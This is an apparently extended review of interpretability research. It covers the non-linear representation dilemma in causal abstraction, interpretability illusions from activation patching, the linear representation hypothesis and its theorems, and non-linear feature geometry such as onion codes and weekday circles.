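Sutter and colleagues address the premise about lost information by proving that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different activations for different inputs. The proof assumes exact real numbers and considers the activations at all positions in the text together. They only conjecture that the result also holds for a single position. Rounding can make two inputs give the same activation there, as in the earlier example of one 9 among many 8s, but this is unlikely to matter on the short prompts researchers usually test. Sutter and colleagues also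 ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network, and no two produced the same activation.

A language model's last layer computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers, so some tokens might never get the top score, whatever the activation. Earlier research found that this is possible but rare, and it hardly matters for a task whose only answers are two common names. The premise about order excludes some algorithms. For example, a chain of forty steps, each depending on the one before, would not fit into twelve layers.

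The last premise looks like the most restrictive, because no language model is right on every prompt. Researchers can avoid this problem by applying the theorem only to the prompts that the model gets right. The premise also matters less in experiments than in the theorem. If every test includes a swap between two different inputs, the network always continues from a mixed code, and the map can supply the right answer even when the network could not have computed it alone.

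### High scores without the ability

Sutter and colleagues tested how easily such maps can be learned, using reversible neural networks of varying complexity as the non-linear maps. They first trained small MLPs, with three layers of 16 neurons, on the task with two pairs of objects. With linear maps, IIA for the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the separate results for the two pairs are accessible in the earlier layers but hard to reach in the third. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

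Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to implement a known algorithm, with its variables held in fixed groups of neurons. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, then whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The other checks the middle pair once, then whether either of the remaining pairs matches. With linear maps, the built-in algorithm scored perfectly and the other algorithm scored only about 75% or 65%, depending on which one was built in. With non-linear maps, both scored nearly the same.

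This is good evidence that linear maps can distinguish algorithms that non-linear maps cannot. But this case favours linear maps, because variables in fixed neurons are already in a form that a linear map can find. An ordinarily trained network might store its variables differently.

The experiments on language models used the two-name task from the circuit studies, in which the model has to name the recipient of a gift. The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is named first or second, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained versions of the two smallest models, which cannot do the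 task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of these small models bunch together late in training, which makes them harder for a map to separate.

The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training went on. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. Three of five models trained from different random starting points gave similar results. Of the other two, one never learned the task, and on the other even the non-linear map gave no good alignment.

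### The dilemma and its predecessor

A linear map can miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly, and there is evidence that networks store some features this way. An unrestricted map misses nothing, but it also finds variables that the network never computes. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

The scores of linear maps closely followed the model's real learning, so it seems reasonable to favour them. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

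The restriction provably works, at least in the two-bit example. For the base input 00, the first number in the activation is 0. If the map is linear, swapping in a value from 11 changes this number by the sum of the changes from 01 and 10. The algorithm requires the sources 01 and 10 to push the number above 0.5, because the two bits in each differ, and requires 11 not to. But two changes above 0.5 also sum to more than 0.5, so no linear map can make this network appear to use $v$.

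Researchers had a similar dispute about probes a few years earlier. A simple probe may miss a property that the activation encodes in a complicated form, but a complex enough probe can compute the property itself, since the activation retains the whole input. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed giving the probe a control task with arbitrary labels to measure how much it could memorise. Others proposed reporting the probe's accuracy together with its complexity, or measuring how short a description of the labels the probe makes possible. According to Sutter and colleagues, the dispute was never settled.

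The theorem shows that causal methods have the same weakness, even though they test whether a network uses a property. A complex $\phi$ can compute the output the algorithm requires and map to an activation that produces it. The swap does change the network's output, but it produces that particular change because of the computation in $\phi$.

The proposals for probes also apply here, with the same difficulties. Researchers could subtract a penalty for the map's complexity from its score, but the theory gives no way to decide how large the penalty for an extra layer should be. A comparison with randomly initialised models, as in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, avoids that choice. The eight-layer map scores about 100% both before and after training, so its score on the trained model is no evidence of what the model learned. The linear map's score rises as the model learns, so it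 does give some information about what the model learned.

### Whether a map works on new inputs

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a search will find it or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues accept both points and describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

One of their own results shows that a map may exist but be hard to learn. For the task with two pairs, they tested an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in a single step. Every kind of map scored about 50% on the trained network, although the theorem suggests that a perfect one should exist. A non-linear map could fit over 99% of 1,000 training pairs but no more than 55% of 1.28 million, probably because it was too small to represent such a complicated function.

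Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical object implements almost any computation if the rules for mapping one to the other are loose enough. David Chalmers and others replied that the object's parts must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Causal abstraction includes this requirement, so Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument.

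They accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that the theorem assigns to it, because the map gives real control over the network's outputs. But the map may not provide a good explanation, which should also predict behaviour on inputs that nobody has examined. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by judging whether each pair matches, the child should also manage with arrows. An explanation that needs a new map for arrows has not identified what the child is doing.

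An experiment by Sutter and colleagues fits this proposal. In their main tests on language models, the test sentences could reuse names from the sentences used to fit the maps. When the two sets shared no names, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map scored reasonably high. The stricter test therefore distinguished a model that can do the task from one that can't, which the main tests had not done.

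However, testing on new inputs from the same distribution is not enough. All the IIA figures for small networks come from pairs that were drawn from the same distribution but not used in the search, and non-linear maps still gave high scores for random networks and for the wrong algorithm. The experiment with new names shows that the map depends on something the model learned, but not that the model learned this particular algorithm, because it did not test whether a non-linear map would also fit a rival algorithm on the trained model.

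Geiger and colleagues cite more direct evidence for linear maps. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task. For example, one task asks whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant changes the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

### Activations that the network never reaches

Another reply is that the proof depends on artificial activations. In the two-bit example, the map sends mixed codes to points such as (0.9, 0.3), which no input produces. Requiring every patched activation to be one that some input produces would rule out this construction.

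Ordinary methods also break such a rule. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$. If coordinates are measured from the centre, the points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. The same happens with nearly every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. Grant and colleagues also found that the distance between natural and patched activations exceeded the natural variation for each of three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

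This can produce false results even with a rotation, as Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024. Consider an activation $(x, y)$. The number $x$ is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but the rest of the network ignores it. The number $y$ strongly affects the output but is 0 on every normal input. Now patch along the diagonal direction, halfway between the two. Moving from a base with $x = -1$ to a source with $x = 1$ changes the activation by

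$$\big(u \cdot (2, 0)\big)\,u = (1, 1), \qquad u = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1).$$

The patch changes the base activation from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. This switches on $y$, so the output changes exactly when the feature does. The effect comes from a pathway that is dormant on normal inputs, even though the direction looks like where the network stores and uses the feature.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention is not flawed merely because it changes parts of the activation that the network ignores. They argued that the apparent illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating results, and that whether they are illusions depends on the definition of causation. Geiger is a co-author of both papers.

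Grant and colleagues' analysis supports part of this reply. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, and a patch adds a vector $n$ with $Wn = 0$, then $W(h + n) = Wh$, so the addition changes nothing that layer computes. They call such departures harmless and reserve "pernicious" for those that activate hidden pathways or change behaviour in contexts that the experiment did not test. A departure can be harmless for one claim but not for another. In the example above, moving $x$ to 0 does not affect the output, but moving $y$ to 1 undermines any claim about how the network normally works.

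Grant and colleagues try to keep patched activations close to natural ones by adding a penalty to the search for the distance between them. In the Alpaca experiment from *Interpretability at Scale*, this reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. On synthetic tasks, a version that applies the penalty only to the directions assigned to variables also improved accuracy on new kinds of input. They present the penalty as a first step towards a solution.

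Even a strict rule would not exclude every spurious map. In the two-bit network, let $\phi$ replace the first number in the activation with $v$ and leave the second unchanged. After any swap, translating back gives one of the four natural activations, and the roundabout algorithm still scores 100%. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar circuit that computes the answer for two pairs directly from all four objects. They accept that the circuit implements the two-step algorithm in their minimal sense, but doubt that this would explain the circuit's success.

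### Linear maps that find too much

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that using only linear maps is not enough to solve these problems. A competent language model chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Nobody would expect it to use "is" after "the man next to the counter" and "are" after "the woman next to the counter", but the paper describes how a linear map can make a model appear to follow this rule.

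Suppose one direction in the activation separates men from women, with −1 for men and 1 for women, and another controls the verb, with −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. Patching along the diagonal from "man" to "woman" raises both values by 1, as in the previous example, so the verb value moves from −0.5 to 0.5 and the output changes from "is" to "are". The model contains both directions, but the connection between gender and the verb exists only in the map. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

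Makelov and colleagues described an illusion in which the direction that changed the output was dormant on normal inputs. Here the direction is in constant use for a different purpose, so a check for dormant directions would not find the problem. *Parasite Features* reports such results in pre-trained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The problem is harder to define precisely than to produce, because the definition requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model, and the paper offers only conditions that should usually be sufficient for independence.

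*Parasite Features* concludes that a high IIA is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. The example with "man" and "woman" also suggests a control, which is to run the same search, with the same kind of map and number of directions, for a rule that the model certainly does not follow. If that rule scores 90%, then a score of 95% for the proposed algorithm is weak evidence that the model uses it.

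## Features as directions: what is proved and what is measured

Linear probes, linear alignment maps and sparse autoencoders all look for directions in activation space. They suit networks that store features as directions, and under the linear representation hypothesis, networks do. Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised the hypothesis in 2022. Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that their wording could mean either that every feature a network uses is a direction (the strong form) or that some features are (the weak form). Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

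### Writing a feature and reading it

The word "represents" hides another ambiguity. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish how a network writes features from how a probe or a later layer can read them. A network writes features linearly if each activation $h$ is a sum of fixed vectors $a_i$, one per feature, multiplied by the features' current values $z_i$:

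$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, a_i.$$

Features can be read linearly if each has a probe vector $b_i$ for which $b_i \cdot h$ is close to $z_i$. Elhage and colleagues treated linear reading as a consequence of linear writing.

When there are few features, a linear probe can read one without interference from the others. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the network represents "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A text about a happy cat gives the sum, (1.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) correctly reads "cat" as 1 because its dot product with the "happy" direction is zero.

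Now suppose the network represents three features with the same two numbers, along directions 120 degrees apart. The three vectors add up to zero, so any linear probe's outputs for them must also add up to zero. A correct probe for one feature would output 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1, so no linear probe can be correct. A non-linear decoder can still succeed if only one feature is present at a time, since it only has to find which of three lines the activation lies on.

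Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the vectors for writing and reading are also different kinds of object. Suppose we double the scale of the first coordinate. A steering vector (1, 1), which researchers add to an activation to change the model's behaviour, becomes (2, 1). A probe (1, 1) has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. A good probe therefore need not be a good steering vector. Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one doesn't automatically support another.

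### How many features fit

A language model probably needs far more features than an activation has numbers. Superposition is the idea that the model represents them anyway, which relies on most features being absent from any given text. Let $m$ be the number of features and $k$ the largest number present at once. The table shows how many numbers an activation must have, using natural logarithms and omitting constant factors.

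| Method of reading | Length of activation | With a million features, ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear decoder | $k \log(m/k)$ is enough | 115 |
| Linear probes | $k^2 \log m$ is enough | 1,382 |
| Linear probes | At least $\dfrac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ is necessary | 500 |

The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover signals from few measurements. Garg and colleagues proved the other two. In all three cases $m$ can grow exponentially with the length of the activation, so linear reading allows superposition. But the activation length that linear reading needs grows roughly with the square of $k$.

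A linear probe needs the extra dimensions because features interfere with each other. A probe for "cat" also responds slightly to every other feature in the text. If each of $k$ features can shift its reading by $\mu$, the total error can reach $k\mu$, so keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ requires $\mu$ to be at most $\varepsilon/k$. Fitting $m$ vectors into a space with overlaps that small takes about $(\log m)/\mu^2$ dimensions, which is $k^2 (\log m)/\varepsilon^2$ when $\mu = \varepsilon/k$. A non-linear decoder finds the combination of features that explains the whole activation and whose values have the smallest total. It can therefore account for the overlaps that a linear probe adds to its reading.

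Better probe vectors can't avoid this requirement. Garg and colleagues show that if the activation has too few dimensions, any large group of features contains a pair that interfere. A theorem about graphs then implies that some feature has at least $2k$ others interfering with it. At least $k$ of these push its reading in the same direction, so a text that contains those $k$ produces a wrong reading. Adding a threshold or a ReLU to the probe barely helps.

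When the constants from the proof are included, guaranteeing an error below 0.5 in the example takes about 22,000 numbers, while activations in the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA-2 language model have 4,096. But the guarantee covers every combination of ten features, including those whose interference all points the same way. If the overlaps had random signs, the typical error would be only about 0.08 with 1,382 numbers. These bounds describe what any layer could store, but they do not show that training produces such an arrangement.

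### What the softmax output implies

Other theorems try to explain why linear structure arises. They start from the last step of a language model, which compares the final activation $\lambda(x)$ for a text $x$ with an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$. Softmax makes the probability of $y$ proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens and taking the logarithm gives

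$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

The log-odds between two tokens are therefore always linear in the final activation, whatever the model has learned.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, also assume that the difference between "queen" and "king" points the same way as the difference between "woman" and "man", and likewise for all such pairs. They prove that this shared direction then works as a linear probe for whether the next word will be male or female. For steering, they prove that if contexts that differ only in gender also differ along one direction, adding a vector in that direction raises the odds of female words without changing concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of the text. They assume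 that these directions exist, so the theorems are not evidence for them.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, including gender, plurals and translation between languages. For 26 of them, the differences between word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. In one example, steering changed the model's most likely continuation of "Long live the" from "king" to "queen". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) later extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal.

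The further finding that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions is less certain. Training does not determine angles, because multiplying all the output vectors by an invertible matrix changes no probability if the activations are adjusted to compensate. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore chose a way of measuring angles under which independent concepts should be perpendicular, and most nearly were. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same geometry appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

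Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, try to derive the shared direction instead of assuming it. In their model of language, every token corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. Suppose the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open. Then each such context's vector has the same dot product with "queen" minus "king" as with "woman" minus "man", so the two differences must be identical except in directions orthogonal to all of these context vectors. This assumption holds if concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for real language.

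Their other argument depends on training. After a context that settles the gender as male, "queen" should have probability zero. Softmax probabilities can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing "king" and "queen" further apart. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent, the standard training method, converges to a single direction in this kind of problem. Every male–female pair is trained on the same contexts, so every pair ends up with the same direction. The proof covers a simplified loss with only one concept, in the limit of infinite training. It also lets each context's vector vary freely, whereas a transformer must compute it from the text.

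In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means parallel. The theory also predicts that differences between contexts align with differences between words for the same concept. In LLaMA-2, the context differences aligned better with word differences for the same concept than with those for unrelated concepts, but much less closely than in the simulations.

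### All models or none

Researchers find similar linear structure in separately trained models, which is surprising because models with quite different activations can give the same outputs. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, ask which linear properties such models must share. Take two models that assign the same probability to every next token after every text. If the activations and the differences between output vectors each span the whole space, one invertible matrix $M$ relates the final activations for all texts:

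$$\lambda_1(x) = M\lambda_2(x).$$

A probe $w$ on the first model then gives the same readings as the probe $M^\top w$ on the second, since $w\cdot M\lambda_2 = (M^\top w)\cdot\lambda_2$. So a feature is linearly readable in both models or in neither. The theorem also covers models whose activations differ in length or don't span the space, but in those cases it constrains only the part of the activation that affects the output, and the rest can be distorted in any way.

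Real models satisfy the premise only roughly, because no two separately trained models give exactly the same probabilities after every text. The theorem also doesn't explain why a property is linear in the first place. Marconato and colleagues note that researchers often see parallel structure in plots of whole activations, which goes beyond what identical outputs guarantee. They suggest the architecture or training algorithm may favour some of the possible models over others.

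### The measurements behind the hypothesis

The experimental evidence is older than the theorems. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from that for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". How often such regularities held depended on the test. Lee and colleagues report that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on an early benchmark but under 30% on a larger one.

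From 2023 on, researchers reported similar results inside language models. Curt Tigges and colleagues found a direction for the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, and Alexander Turner and colleagues shifted text from negative to positive by adding a vector to activations. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from LLaMA-2 and Pythia. Samuel Marks and Tegmark identified a direction for truth. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory and mechanisms in language models, reports that a simple linear probe of this kind separated true from false statements across many topics.

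Together these results are strong evidence that many features can be read linearly. They don't show that the model writes the features linearly, and only the steering experiments test whether it uses them. Some of the information may come directly from the input words, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found for places in Pythia-160m.

### Black and white, mine and yours

One of the most cited cases involves a small GPT model trained on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. The model was never shown a board. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues used linear probes to test whether its activations contained the state of the board. As Lee and colleagues report, probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent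 ("yours") reached 99%.

The two descriptions contain the same information once we know whose turn it is:

| Player to move | "Mine" | "Yours" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | black | white |
| White | white | black |

The colour is the exclusive or of "mine or yours" and the player to move. If the model stores these two features along different directions, a linear probe can get the colour right in at most three of the four cases, while a non-linear probe can get all four right.

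If the researchers had stopped at black and white, they could have reported a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. Instead they redefined the feature, and the same network became a leading example in favour of the hypothesis. The redefinition makes sense because the rules are the same for both players and the model has to predict moves for each in turn. But a researcher who can redefine the feature after seeing the result can always make the hypothesis hold. In the extreme case, they could pick a random direction and define a feature as "the activation points this way", which the network would represent linearly by definition.

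"Mine or yours" is far from arbitrary, since it is defined in terms of the board and not the activations. But if this definition was chosen because it gave a high probe score, the score alone can't show that the model uses the feature. Changing the activation along this direction and checking whether the predicted moves change accordingly would be better evidence, as would fixing the definition in advance and testing it on a newly trained model.

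### Making the hypothesis testable

The strong hypothesis can be refuted, and researchers have found apparent counterexamples, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak hypothesis is much harder to refute because, taken literally, a single linear feature makes it true, however many others are non-linear. Lee and colleagues add that supporting evidence from one model doesn't automatically apply to another with different training data or a different architecture.

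They propose that every claim should name a model, a layer $l$, a feature $y$ and a dataset $D$. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell\big(W h_l(x)+b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the activation, $\ell$ measures the error and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance chosen beforehand. A claim that the model uses the feature needs a separate intervention that changes the output as predicted. On this definition, the Othello results are two findings about two features, one negative and one positive. The definition covers reading and use, but it doesn't require the activation to be a sum of feature vectors, so it leaves linear writing untested.

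A theory that predicted which features are linear would be more useful than a longer list of examples. In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues took a step towards one by testing the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B. They checked whether a single linear map could turn a middle-layer activation for a subject, such as a country, into the final activation for a related object, such as its capital. This tended to work when the subject and object often occurred together in the training data, and to fail for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives, even though earlier work had found that models can recall such relations accurately. Lee and colleagues consider it an open question whether frequency causes the linearity or is only correlated with it.

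### Theorems for the last layer, experiments in the middle

Most practical work uses middle layers. In the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, probes and steering for sentiment worked best there and less well towards the last layers. Probes for place in those studies stopped improving about halfway through the network. In a comparison covering truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, the 15th of 28 layers was most effective. But several of the known non-linear representations appeared in the last layer.

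The softmax theorems don't apply to these middle layers. If $F$ stands for all the layers after a middle activation $h$, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are

$$F(h)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big),$$

and $F$ is not linear. The residual stream does carry $h$ forward to the end, but every later layer adds something that depends on $h$ in a non-linear way. Park, Choe and Veitch say explicitly that they do not address intermediate activations. More recent theory often starts from the same place: *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) still defines linear representation through the softmax output.

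At every layer, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation raises its dot product with $v$, which is the probe's reading, by $\alpha\|v\|^2$. This guarantees a change in the probe's reading but not in the model's output. Nobody has yet explained why linear structure is clearest in the middle layers, where no theorem predicts it. For now, the only way to justify relying on a truth probe at a middle layer is to test that probe in the same model and on the kind of text where people will use it.

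## Features stored by magnitude or along curves

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is false if a network uses even one feature that is not a direction. Researchers have proposed two kinds of exception. Some networks store several features along the same direction at different magnitudes, and some arrange a feature's values along a curve, such as a circle for the days of the week.

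### Three digits in one number

The number 0.472 stores three digits. A linear readout can only multiply the number by one constant and add another, so it cannot recover the middle digit. It would have to output 7 for both 0.472 and 0.572, which is only possible if it multiplies by zero, and then it would output 7 for every number.

Extracting the digits of 0.472 from left to right recovers all three. Multiplying by 10 and dropping the decimals gives 4. Subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.072, which gives the 7. Subtracting 0.07 then leaves 0.002, which gives the 2. Dropping the decimals is non-linear, and each step depends on the result of the one before.

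The same trick works with vectors. Suppose every token has its own vector, and these vectors are about equally long and point in clearly different directions. A network can then store the sequence a, b, c as

$$h = e_a + \gamma\, e_b + \gamma^2 e_c.$$

The largest term gives the first token. Once the network subtracts it, the second token's term is the largest. For this to work, each token has to outweigh everything after it. Relative to the current token, the later terms add up to at most

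$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is below 1 whenever $\gamma$ is below 0.5. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, built a toy network that works this way with $\gamma = 0.4$, and all five trained copies repeated their test sequences perfectly. They call the scheme an onion representation because the network reads it by peeling off layers.

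### Networks that learn the trick by themselves

The toy network had its scales built in, but the gated recurrent units (GRUs) in the main experiment had to learn a solution during training. A GRU reads one token at a time and stores information about what it has read in a single vector, the hidden state. Csordás and colleagues trained five GRUs at each of six sizes to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a marker, and then repeat the sequence. During the repetition, each output became the next input.

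They first tested the linear hypothesis, that each position in the sequence has its own subspace (a group of directions) in the hidden state. They used a version of distributed alignment search that also learns which directions belong to which position. If the hypothesis is right, swapping one position's subspace between two runs should change only that token in the output. This failed in the smaller networks, so they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and then a magnitude-based intervention.

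| Size of hidden state | Network's accuracy | Swapping subspaces for single tokens | Swapping subspaces for pairs | Magnitude-based intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The magnitude-based intervention replaces the token at position $j$ by adding a scaled difference between two learned token vectors:

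$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in the hidden state has its own scale. The same 30 token vectors apply at all nine positions, and only $s_j$ depends on position. When Csordás and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removes the learned decay, accuracy fell to 21%.

The decay comes from the GRU's gates. At each step the network mixes its old state with a new candidate $u_t$:

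$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t,$$

where the gate $z_t$ contains numbers between 0 and 1. In the networks of size 64, all the gates close gradually and together as the sequence goes on. Suppose they take the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0.08 for three tokens. The first token enters at 0.5, and the next two steps shrink it to $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.92 = 0.37$. The second ends at 0.18 and the third at 0.08, so each token is roughly half as strong as the one before. In the networks of size 1,024, the gates close sharply and at different times. Each position then freezes its own group of numbers, which gives it a linear subspace.

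### Whether the intervention could fit anything

An unrestricted non-linear map can make a network appear to implement any algorithm that solves its task, so a successful non-linear intervention needs some scrutiny. This intervention has little freedom: at size 64 it consists of 34 vectors, while a separate vector for every token at every position would have required 270. Those 34 vectors contain 2,176 adjustable numbers. A rotation of the same space has a similar number, 2,016, and the searches that used rotations scored 0% and 1%.

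The magnitude-based intervention can also fail, as it did on further GRUs that Csordás and colleagues trained. These networks did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, so they could not remove stored tokens one at a time. At size 64, the intervention scored only 41% on them, while swapping the subspaces that store token pairs scored 95%. This second result shows that the linear search can succeed in a network this small, so small size alone does not explain its failure on the original networks.

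The intervention's success alone is weaker evidence, because it also scores over 90% on large networks that do have linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that its separate scales for each number let it imitate gates that close at different times. The case for magnitude coding in the small networks therefore depends on both results together, along with a third from probes. In the networks of size 64, a linear probe that had to name the whole sequence at once was right 1% of the time, and a small MLP 4%. A probe that repeatedly found the strongest token and subtracted it reached 97%. A deeper one-step decoder might still work, since a deep enough network can do the repeated subtraction internally.

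Storing sequences this way helps small networks because it requires fewer distinguishable directions. With 30 tokens and nine positions, a linear code must distinguish 270 combinations using 64 numbers, while an onion needs only 30 directions. Limited space does not fully explain the onion, though, because a linear probe read 89% of sequences from networks of the same size that could not peel. The onion also depends on feeding outputs back into the network.

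In its ideal form, an onion's hidden state is still a sum of fixed vectors, one for each token at each position, so it meets the definition of linear writing that Garg and colleagues use. Linear reading fails because a token has the same direction at every position, so any probe along that direction picks up the token at all of them. The claim that features are "directions" is therefore false for these networks if it means that each feature has its own direction.

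### Circles, helices and a sphere

Features on curves violate the hypothesis in a different way. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Lee and colleagues list GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B among the models where researchers have found these circles. The models rotate the circle to answer "what day is 5 days after Friday?", according to the summary of this work in *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026).

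A circle suits the days because Sunday is next to Monday, whereas a single direction would put them at opposite ends. If $d$ counts the days from 0 to 6, their positions are

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right),$$

and adding $k$ days turns the vector by $2\pi k/7$. Rotation is a linear operation, and a linear probe can still read each day. The dot product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and lower for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 identifies Monday.

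Numbers have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a number $a$ by its size and its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 37 and 47 share a position because they have the same last digit. The size changes steadily while the circles turn, so the whole shape is a helix. The circles also help with addition, since

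$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

gives the position of a sum from the positions of the two numbers. In GPT-J, patching showed that a helix for $a + b$ describes the activation at the last token well.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then tested the helix on five other tasks, and it affected the output in all of them. In three (dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder, multiplying by 1.5, and solving $x - a = 0$), its effect was smaller than that of a baseline from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without assuming any shape. The models may therefore store something about numbers that the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark are confident only that the models use the helix for addition.

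*Sky sphere representation in language models* describes a sphere formed by 38 selected night-sky objects in the activations of Mistral Large 2. According to the paper, this is the first known curved feature of more than one dimension that does not split into one-dimensional parts. Lee and colleagues also list a spiral for the periodic table in a 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

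Even if a model's activations for the seven weekdays lie on a circle, the points between them may not represent anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on three models, with their main results from Llama-3.1-8B. They moved a weekday's activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured the effect on the output. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The model behaved as if it had seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

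Time of day seemed most likely to fill the gaps between weekdays on the circle, since Engels and colleagues had found that late hours shift a day's activation towards the next day. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" to the sentence shifted the activation by a similar amount. When they had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the predicted hour, but moving it the same distance in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

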